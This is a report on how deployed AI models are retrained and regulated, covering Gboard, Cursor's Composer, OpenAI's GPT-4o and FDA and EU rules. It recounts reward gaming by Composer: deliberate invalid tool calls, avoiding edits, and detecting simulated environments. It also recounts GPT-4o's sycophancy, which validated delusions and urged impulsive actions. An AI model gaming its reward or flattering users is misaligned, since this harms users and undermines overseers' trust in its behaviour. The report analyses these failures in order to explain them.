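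The effects on typing itself were smaller. With the new British English ranking model, people changed about 2 per cent fewer words and typed 0.38 per cent faster. Averages like these are good evidence that an update helped users overall, though some people may still type worse. They also can't show what a given phone learned. If Margaret's keyboard started suggesting "Mags", an A/B test couldn't show whether the word came from her own phone's data or from the shared model. Differential privacy makes it hard by design to trace anything in the shared model back to her.

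Google has also reduced how much the models need to learn from users. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used large language models to write text resembling phone conversations, for example by prompting a model to imagine messaging family and produce the chat. Xu and Zhang report that a keyboard model first trained on this text predicted the next word 22.8 per cent better, in relative terms, than one first trained on ordinary web text. The advantage was slight after both models had also trained on real typing, a stage Google still considers essential before release.

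### From updates to encrypted uploads

Federated learning is slow because it needs huge numbers of phones to be idle, charging and online at the right time. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect on one Japanese keyboard model. Over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any.

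Google's newer system moves the training off the phone. The phone encrypts its training examples, checks that Google has listed the programs approved to decrypt them in a public log, and then uploads the examples once. Those programs can decrypt the examples only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server whose memory the operator can't read. Outside experts can read the programs' code in the log and confirm that it adds the promised noise. With the older system, owners couldn't check what Google's servers did with the updates.

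For Japanese, the new system collected examples from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of them. Google also tested an English model on groups of 3.5 million phones. Its ρ was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model (a lower ρ means stronger privacy), and training took three weeks instead of two months. Typing speed and the share of words people changed stayed about the same.

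The drawback is that training examples now leave the phone. Google still tells users on its help page that federated learning doesn't send it what they type, which fits the older design better. Under the new one, encryption and secure hardware prevent Google from reading the examples, but Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this type has known weaknesses. Google calls both systems federated learning, since it broadened its definition in 2024 to cover any system that gives devices enough control over how others use their data. The new system doesn't meet the narrower definition, in which phones compute updates and the server combines only those updates.

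Google had put it into production by September 2026. The English model used for comparison came from the older system and was still in production during the test, so Gboard probably contained both kinds of model that year.

Google Research's *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* describes how Google uses a related method, with differential privacy and secure server hardware, to find words missing from Gboard's vocabulary. Google says the "Help improve messages" setting in Google Messages lets it use federated technology to improve features such as Smart Reply.

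### Why phones rarely train large models

Gboard's next-word and ranking models had between 2.4 and 6.4 million weights in 2023. The language models built into phones are hundreds of times larger. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit for private federated training on phones at about 10 million weights. The new server-based system had not exceeded that limit by September 2026.

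To improve Gboard's proofreading feature, which uses a model with billions of weights, Google asked a large Gemini model to add typical grammar mistakes to clean sentences and then correct them. Google kept only the cases in which the correction restored the original, which removed about 40 per cent, and added simulated typing errors. It then scored the sentences with two small models of about 8 million weights, one trained only on public text and the other trained further on users' typing through federated learning. Sentences to which the second model gave a relatively higher probability counted for more when Google trained an adapter for Gemini Nano. This training took place on Google's servers, so phones did not have to train the large model. Key measures in live tests improved by 2.47 to 7.18 per cent.

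Training a large model on the phone itself is possible. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) describes training an open model with 3 billion weights on an iPhone 17 Pro, using people's past product reviews and ratings.

Memory was the first obstacle. Training every weight with a standard method requires four numbers for each: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. At two bytes per number, 3 billion weights need 24 GB. The phone has 12 GB, and iOS shut down the training app whenever it used more than about 6 GB. The researchers cut memory use to 4.1 GB by training only a small adapter, storing the base weights at lower precision and recalculating intermediate results instead of keeping them. A model with 8 billion weights still didn't fit when a training example was longer than a short paragraph. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) reports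 that on phones with 8 GB, even some models with half a billion weights or fewer ran out of memory until developers applied similar savings.

Training on one person's 405 reviews took 1.74 hours and used 47 per cent of a full battery charge. With 987 reviews, the phone ran out of power a little over halfway through. It also heated up and slowed to about half its initial speed, and iOS required the app to stay open with the screen on. Training overnight on a charger would solve the battery problem, but iOS does not give background tasks of this kind enough time or access to the graphics processor.

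The benefits varied by user and task. On a film-tagging task, adapters trained on the phone raised accuracy from 36.6 to 48.6 per cent across all questions, nearly the same gain as adapters trained on a server. But a few heavy users supplied many of the questions, and the average gain per user was only 2.7 percentage points. People with fewer than 100 past examples gained between 0 and 4 points, while the eight with more gained 17. Most people's adapters therefore took only minutes to train but improved accuracy little. In server tests on other tasks, such as writing news headlines, personal adapters made almost no difference, and on two tasks the scores fell slightly.

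These benchmarks also include feedback from users, such as the tag a user chose for a film or the rating given with a review, which everyday use often lacks. If someone asks a phone to summarise an email and then closes the app, the phone has no data showing whether the summary was useful. Training the model as though the user had approved the summary could make it worse.

According to Geyko and colleagues, phones in October 2026 came with language models whose weights were identical for every user. This is a background remark in their paper, not the result of a product survey, but their other findings support it. MLX, Apple's software for running and training models, contained a fast routine for the most demanding part of on-device training, but the routine was faulty and MLX never used it. Nobody had noticed the fault, apparently because nobody was training models in a way that needed the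 routine. Of ten other software packages the researchers examined, nine had no such routine. A manufacturer could have private software that does the job, so these findings don't rule out an unusual product, but they suggest that on-device training was rare.

Even with better software, a maker would have millions of models to test instead of one checkpoint if every phone trained its own adapter. Those models would be trained on data the maker has promised not to see. Each might also have lost some earlier ability, and every phone would have to retrain its adapter whenever the base model changed.

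Google faced a small version of this problem when it considered fine-tuning the keyboard model separately on each phone. Fine-tuning helped a significant share of users, but Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) warned in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* that the company had to avoid making the keyboard worse for others. A phone could check this by comparing the personal model with the shared one on sentences it had set aside, and keeping whichever predicted them better. That would work reasonably well for a keyboard, where the next word the owner types is the correct answer, but for an assistant it would miss any fault that the owner's past requests didn't reveal, such as a new tendency to give dangerous medical advice.

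## Production reports: retraining on servers from users' behaviour

A company that retrains a model on its own servers can use the behaviour of all its users at once. Makers of chat assistants usually do this every few weeks or months. Cursor, which makes programming software, has cut the interval to a few hours, and some recommendation feeds have updated part of their models' weights within minutes.

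### The ordinary cycle of a chat assistant

In May 2025, after one of its updates had gone wrong, OpenAI published an unusually full account of them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in the year since the model's launch.

For each update, OpenAI starts with a model that it has already trained to predict text and trains it to imitate good replies written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a program scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score, called a reward, combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Engineers test many small changes to this process separately, then merge the promising ones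 into a single candidate.

OpenAI then runs automatic tests of the candidate's skills, such as mathematics and coding, as well as safety tests. Experienced staff also talk to it, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI runs a small A/B test and compares users' ratings and habits. In early 2025, a bad result on the main safety tests could block a launch, but OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mostly to track progress.

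### Whose chats go into training

ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* explains that the setting that allows this training is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts.

Anthropic had not trained on consumer chats before 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* told existing users that after 8 October 2025 they would have to allow or refuse training to keep using Claude. Anthropic presented this as a choice, while heise online's *Opt-out required* described it as a right to object to training that would otherwise happen. Google's equivalent setting, described in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, is Keep Activity. In March 2025 the setting had an earlier name and was on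 by default for adults.

| Assistant | The user's control | What the company may still train on after a refusal | Chats left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "Improve the model for everyone", on by default for personal accounts | Whole conversations in which the user rates a reply | Temporary chats; business accounts, unless they opt in |
| Claude | A choice at sign-up, which users can change later | Rated conversations; chats flagged for safety review, to train models that detect misuse | Incognito chats; commercial accounts have separate terms |
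| Gemini | Keep Activity | Feedback, with up to 24 hours of the user's recent chats | Temporary chats, unless the user sends feedback |

Even after opting out of training, a ChatGPT user who clicks the thumbs-down button on a bad answer may be giving OpenAI the whole conversation to train on. Google says in its notice that its settings don't stop it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services, but it promises not to use chats to improve its AI models if the user has turned Keep Activity off and sent no feedback.

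Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that after a user opts out, their earlier data stays in models the company has already trained and in training runs that have already begun. Google keeps chats for up to three years once its human reviewers have seen them, even if the user deletes them. These reviewers also suggest better replies, which Google uses to improve later responses, so a chat can influence a model through a reply that a reviewer wrote.

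The policies set out what data each company may train on, but not which conversations went into a particular checkpoint or how much any of them changed it.

### A new model every two hours

Cursor's editor includes Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next change and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In 2025 the model handled over 400 million requests a day, which gave Cursor a large record of the suggestions people accepted and rejected. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company used this record to train the model with reinforcement learning (RL).

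Tab made too many unwanted suggestions. GitHub's rival product, Copilot, had dealt with this problem by adding a filter that hid low-scoring suggestions. Cursor chose instead to change Tab's weights so that it would make fewer unwanted suggestions.

In a simplified version of Cursor's method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

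0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only if p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25 per cent. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15. A model trained to maximise this reward should therefore stay silent when acceptance is unlikely, even without an explicit rule to do so. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on jumps to other parts of the code.

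To train on these rewards, Cursor uses a policy gradient. In its basic form, each example changes the weights as follows:

θ ← θ + ηR∇log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation (the code on the screen), a is the action the model took, R is the reward and π(a | s) is the probability the model gave to that action. The gradient, ∇log π, is the direction of weight change that makes the action more likely. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

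Suppose the model shows a suggestion with probability 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is a single adjustable number. At z = 0, the probability is 50 per cent and the gradient for showing is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, an acceptance raises z by 0.375 and the probability to 59 per cent, while a rejection lowers z by 0.125 and the probability to 47 per cent. These changes cancel out on average if users accept one suggestion in four, which matches the 25 per cent threshold.

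The calculation is valid only for actions chosen by the model being trained. After a training step changes the weights, the old examples come from a slightly different model, so Cursor has to release the new one and collect fresh examples. This is the main reason for the rapid releases. In 2025, releasing a checkpoint and gathering the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 per cent higher share of them. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests was the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Almost all of the benefit to programmers came from seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want.

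### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, edits them and runs commands over many steps, so judging its work is harder than counting key presses. Most of its training takes place in simulated sessions. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company further trained Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, on code and then gave it practice tasks in copies of the Cursor software.

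Simulating a programmer is harder than simulating the programmer's computer, which is fairly easy. The model can also behave differently in a simulation. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that it can sometimes detect whether its environment is real. Cursor therefore added training on actual use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this training step by step.

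Cursor's editor records how people respond to the current checkpoint. The company collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts them into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and, if the results are good, releases it to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. The process takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day.

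Cursor compared the result with an unmodified version of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and waiting time fell by 10.3 per cent. If 100 in every 1,000 replies had drawn a dissatisfied message before, a relative fall of 3.13 per cent would leave about 97. This improvement is modest, but may be worthwhile with so many users.

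Cursor doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or a margin of error. The measures are also close to what Cursor appears to train the model on, since part of the reward comes from the model's edits. An agent could raise the share of edits that survive by making only the safest ones, so that figure would be more convincing if Cursor also reported the number of edits made and tasks completed. Cursor is describing its own product, and outsiders can rarely repeat such a test because they lack the checkpoints and the users.

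Shorter retraining intervals depend on quick feedback. Most users respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, but Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks and get feedback only every few hours or less often. Feedback on a finished task is clearer than feedback on a single edit, but it arrives later, so retraining may slow down as tasks get longer.

Cursor also uses data on users' behaviour to train models for ordinary releases. Its *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained the model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including exchanges between programmers and agents. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product had become Grok Build by the end of November. It is unclear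 whether the five-hour loop is still running after these changes.

### Feeds that train almost continuously

Recommendation feeds went further several years earlier. *Monolith* (2022) describes a system built at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that trained on users' actions as they arrived. Such a system holds a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user and each item it can recommend. Someone's clicks mainly affect a few of these lists, so the system could copy only the recently changed ones to the servers that chose recommendations, every few minutes. The weights shared by all users changed more slowly, and the engineers updated them less often.

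The paper is good evidence that a company could run such a system for real users in 2022, but it doesn't establish how TikTok's feed works in 2026. A feed is a simpler case than a chat assistant because it ranks existing posts or advertisements and soon gets data on whether someone clicked. A bad update can still move harmful or dull material up the list, but it can't produce new medical advice. New versions are only minutes apart, which is too little time for anyone to examine each one first, so staff have to set the rules beforehand and watch the results.

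### Who controls the loop

Composer's training loop is scheduled retraining at very short intervals. It looks rather like a model training itself, because each new round uses Composer's own output. But a program written by Cursor's staff, not the model, starts the training and puts the new weights into use, and the staff can stop it.

The staff's most important decision is how to define the reward. Cursor has found two cases in which Composer earned higher rewards by doing worse work.

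Composer often calls tools, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Suppose a successful task earns a reward of 1 and a failed one −1. A task with a 30 per cent chance of success then has an average reward of −0.4, while an attempt that ends in an invalid call is discarded and gets no penalty. Training therefore makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely and invalid calls more likely, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor describes these calls as deliberate, though training would make them more likely whether or not the model had anything like an intention. The company fixed the problem by keeping the examples with invalid calls and giving them a negative reward.

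In the other case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it was not penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions, because a question is often the right response to an unclear request. But the reward never gave Composer an incentive to return to editing, and without intervention the rate of edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised. Cursor has not published the new formula.

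Simulated training produces similar faults. The Composer 2 report mentions versions that left long passages of reasoning in code comments or used no tool except the terminal. Staff watched for odd behaviour there too, and added rewards to correct it.

After the training step, Cursor runs regression tests, which check that a new version hasn't become worse at things the old one did well. The main one, CursorBench, uses tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. The typical task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests. Other tests cover unclear requests, interruptions, and questions that should be answered without editing any code. If Cursor tested every checkpoint only on these questions, a model that had nearly stopped editing could easily pass.

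Tests can also lose their value by accident. The Composer 2 report argued that using tasks from Cursor's private sessions avoided the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. Cursor later admitted that an old copy of its own code had accidentally entered the training data for Grok 4.5, giving that model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. It removed the code from the data for future models and left the score out of its announcement. Other qualities are hard to test. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that existing benchmarks capture communication style poorly, although it affects how useful the model is.

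The release decision is the least clear part of the process. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that Cursor deploys a checkpoint if its results are good, but they don't say whether an employee approves each one or software applies a pass mark. Automatic approval would be convenient with several releases a day. People would still have chosen the tests and the pass mark, so they would have considerably more control than in autonomous self-modification, though less than if someone examined every version.

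Cursor argues that real users make this kind of training easier to correct. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people trying to finish their work will notice and complain. The argument is plausible for code, because code either runs or doesn't, but weaker where users enjoy the fault, as happened with ChatGPT in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

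OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT then started to praise almost any idea a user proposed. People reported that it supported even delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). This tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice is usually called sycophancy. OpenAI said that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

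The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total and user ratings for the rest, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.66. If the main signal's share falls to 60 per cent, training favours the flattering reply instead, by 0.72 to 0.64, even though the individual scores are the same.

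Before the launch, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. The automatic tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company was already researching related problems. In the A/B test, users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

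The A/B test couldn't have been conclusive, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped make the model sycophantic. A user may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up and regret acting on it a month later. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the effect because it required no new weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults across a large service. OpenAI could do this because it still had the old checkpoint and knew that it behaved acceptably. Restoring the model could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

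Within days of the incident, OpenAI promised to change its procedure. Problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a launch even if the A/B test looked good and nobody could measure the problem precisely. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to staff who try the model by hand, and sometimes let volunteers use a version before release. It had said little about this update because it expected the effect to be small, and it promised to announce subtle updates in future. Outside measurement would be needed to establish whether users later received fewer unannounced changes.

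The episode also suggests a problem with faster schedules. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the fault. At one release every five hours, Cursor would have issued about 14 checkpoints in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before. If users had rewarded the flattery, each round could have strengthened it, and engineers would have had to work out which checkpoint was the last good one. OpenAI's main remedy was to give more attention to experts who spend significant time with a model before launch, which would be hard to do for a new version every five hours.

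## Laws and product approvals: which changes are allowed in cars, medical devices and other products

Cursor could release a new model every five hours because no outside body had to approve it. A company that sells a medical device in the United States or a car in Europe often needs an authority's approval before the first sale, and sometimes again before an update. The laws that require these approvals are public, and so are many of the approval files.

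### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most software meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease as a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, none of which appears to use generative AI. Most reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely the same. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission, so a company that wanted to retrain its model monthly could face a review each time.

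Since 2022, US law has allowed a maker to submit a predetermined change control plan together with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later carry out the planned changes without asking the FDA again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain, and the August 2025 version keeps them. In their summary of that version, the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress that a plan covers only the changes it specifies.

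FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers, gives a hypothetical example. The maker of an imaging system that highlights possibly cancerous areas wants to retrain its model to work faster. The first part of the maker's plan, the description of modifications, specifies this change. The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the maker will collect data, retrain and test the model, and deliver the update. It also sets minimum levels in advance for the new model's sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it does not flag). The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

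In the example, retraining makes the system 20 per cent faster and its accuracy remains statistically equivalent, so the maker can release the new model without another submission. The maker then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan doesn't mention doses, so this change needs a new submission.

If a maker released a retrained model that had missed its pass mark, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it or seek an injunction. Makers can't use a plan to give a device a new intended use. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a few specific changes that the maker can test, such as better accuracy after retraining on new data, or compatibility with another model of scanner.

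The impact assessment compares each modified version with the original device as well as the previous version. Otherwise, small losses could add up. If each new version were allowed to lose one percentage point of sensitivity compared with the last, ten updates could lower a device's sensitivity from 90 to 80 per cent without any update breaking the rule.

### Whether any authorised device keeps learning

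The FDA's guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, which the agency also calls continuous learning, so a device that learns this way is legally possible in the United States. A plan should state whether a person takes part in each change, how often changes will happen, and whether they will be the same on all devices or differ by hospital or patient. For automatic changes, the FDA suggests limiting what the software may alter, and it urges makers to discuss these plans with the agency early.

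Few makers have used even the ordinary kind of plan, which is optional. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 per cent, had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers found that public information about 72 per cent of the plans included a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Among plans with a notification method, 33 per cent used a message in the product itself and 70 per cent relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, so a user who doesn't reread these could easily miss that the model had changed.

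In December 2024, MedTech Dive reported that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt over time. In October 2026, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues still described marketed devices as "generally locked" in *AEGIS*. Public summaries are too incomplete to rule out an exception, but there is no good evidence that any authorised device changes its weights continuously while patients use it. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review from late 2026, cautions that an authorised plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

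Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a scheduled retraining of this locked device under a plan whose requirements the FDA had approved in advance. The retrained model had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and it could not perform worse than the old version for particular groups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

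### Apple's blood pressure notifications

In September 2025, the FDA cleared an Apple Watch feature that warns people who may have high blood pressure, along with a plan for changing the feature (FDA, 2025). The FDA's database also lists the plan as authorised.

The watch shines light into the skin and measures how the reflected light varies with blood flow. A model on the watch gives each usable reading a risk score. The iPhone combines the scores from 30-day periods and sends a notification if it finds a pattern that suggests hypertension. The feature does not measure blood pressure, and not getting a notification does not mean the wearer is healthy.

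Apple trained the model in two stages. It first trained a large network on unlabelled sensor data from over 86,000 people to learn general features of the signal. It then trained a simpler model on top, using data from over 9,800 people who had also measured their blood pressure at home. Apple divided the data into four sets, with no person in more than one. It used three during development, then locked the model and tested it on the fourth.

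Apple's hypertension notification feature has a sensitivity of 41.2 per cent and a specificity of 92.3 per cent. Among 1,000 adults of whom 314 have undiagnosed hypertension, the share Apple assumed, the feature would notify about 129 of the 314 and miss 185. It would also wrongly notify about 53 of the other 686, so about 71 per cent of notifications would be correct.

The exact wording of a plan matters because a change that reduces missed cases can increase false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan allowed neither sensitivity nor specificity to fall. A retrained model with a sensitivity of 50 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent would detect 28 more cases among the 1,000 adults but raise 16 more false alarms. Some doctors might prefer it, but Apple would need a new submission to release it because its specificity would be lower.

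The model uses a wearer's own readings to determine whether that person receives an alert, but it is locked, so wearing the watch for a year does not retrain it. The clearance letter repeats the legal rule that Apple may make changes consistent with the plan without a new notification to the FDA, but it does not show that Apple has made any.

The FDA cleared Apple's feature as substantially equivalent to Viz HCM, a prescription tool that looks for a different heart condition in hospital recordings. The comparison was fairly loose, but the FDA accepted it because both products use machine learning to flag a possible cardiovascular disease for further tests, and because it judged that the differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness.

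### A hearing aid that its owner adjusts

Samsung's earbud hearing aid software, which the FDA (2026) cleared with a change plan on 31 July 2026, adapts much more to its user. The owner takes a hearing test on a phone. The software then uses a published formula to calculate how much to amplify each range of sound, and the owner can adjust the result. Two people with the same earbuds may hear quite different sound, but their data has changed settings, not a model's weights.

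Samsung tested the fitting process, so the FDA did not have to examine each owner's settings. People who fitted the device themselves reported a similar benefit to people whose device a clinician had fitted. In a separate test of 15 people with hearing loss, nobody made a mistake that could have caused clinical harm. Samsung also measured the maximum output at 111.9 decibels, which is within the legal limit for hearing aids sold without a prescription. This on-device personalisation stays within limits the FDA has checked. It is easier to approve than changes to a model's weights because the formula and the maximum volume stay the same.

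Samsung compared its hearing aid feature to Apple's earlier one, which had led the FDA to write rules for this class of software. The rules require, among other things, that a maker with a change plan document the planned modifications.

### Cars: one tested version for many vehicles

UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates to cars in the EU and other places that apply it. The EU has required compliance for new types of car since July 2022 and for all new cars since July 2024. An authority inspects the manufacturer's procedures for managing updates, then issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

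Before each update, the manufacturer must identify the cars that should receive it and confirm that it works with their hardware and software. It must also assess whether the update affects anything the authority approved, such as steering or braking. If the update changes approved characteristics, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. Otherwise, the manufacturer can record its assessment and release the update. The regulation also requires protection against tampering, similar to the protection phones use for their model files.

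The manufacturer must also tell owners the purpose of an over-the-air update and what it will change. If installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement does not give owners the right to reverse an update that installed successfully, for example because the new version brakes more abruptly.

Regulation 156 has no special procedure for a car that trains its own model. Such a car would fit the rules badly, because the manufacturer has to identify every version of the approved software and be able to verify that a car contains it. If a car's braking network adjusted itself during a drive, its weights would no longer match any version in the manufacturer's records. This is an inference from the regulation's requirements, which do not explicitly ban such cars.

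Tesla's public descriptions of its driver-assistance software show how a manufacturer can learn from its cars without this problem. At a 2019 investor event, Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, gave the example of a bicycle on a rack behind a car. The network had detected a car and a separate bicycle, when for driving purposes they were one object. Tesla collected similar images from its fleet, had people label them correctly, and retrained the network on its own computers. It could then send the new weights to the cars in an update. A car supplies examples and receives the same trained model as other cars with the same hardware and software.

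The amount of computing also makes training in the car implausible. Tesla has said on its website that a full build of Autopilot involves 48 networks and takes 70,000 hours of processor time to train, which would be about eight years on a single processor of that type. Tesla does describe new cameras calibrating themselves during a car's first drives, because their exact position varies slightly from car to car, but measuring a camera's position is different from learning how to drive. The company's documents describe no training of the driving networks in individual cars, though outsiders can't inspect all of its software.

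The United States does not apply Regulation 156. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. In December 2023, Tesla recalled over two million cars because Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane, did not do enough to ensure that drivers paid attention. Tesla carried out the recall through an over-the-air update that made warnings more prominent and added checks on when drivers could use the feature.

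The recall changed the behaviour of a whole fleet, but the remedy was mainly alerts and controls around the driving model. In April 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, partly because crashes had continued. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

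The EU's 2024 AI Act explicitly covers AI that adapts after sale. Its strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and systems for purposes such as recruitment. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. A provider could in principle let a model adjust itself within those limits without a new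 assessment.

Article 15 also requires the provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of biased feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from, and to address any loops that remain. For example, a recruitment model might recommend few applicants from one university. Employers then hire few of them, and the model learns from the hiring records that such applicants rarely succeed.

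These provisions resemble the FDA's change plans but contain much less practical detail. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely providers must define their planned changes. The term "substantial modification" also has no single counterpart in the EU's separate law on medical devices. Afdideh and colleagues conclude that the EU has no equivalent of the FDA's plans, although makers of medical AI will have to satisfy both EU laws. A company could therefore describe its planned changes in good faith and still be unsure whether a later update requires a new assessment.

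The timetable has also been uncertain. The Act as adopted applied the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to listed purposes such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. As of December 2026, the rules do not yet bind medical devices under either timetable. Whether they bind recruitment software depends on whether the postponement took legal effect.

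Most of the products described so far fall outside these high-risk rules. The Act leaves cars largely to vehicle-approval law. It does not class a system as high-risk merely for confirming that a person is who they claim to be, as Face ID does. An ordinary chat assistant is not automatically high-risk either. Since 2 August 2025, the makers of the general-purpose models behind such assistants have had separate duties, including providing technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, evaluating them and reducing serious risks, but they do not need a regulator's approval for each new checkpoint.

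### Who pays when a product learns something harmful

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces continues to cover products sold earlier. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, including software supplied over the internet. It makes manufacturers pay compensation if a defective product causes certain kinds of harm, but does not require changes to be approved in advance.

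A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

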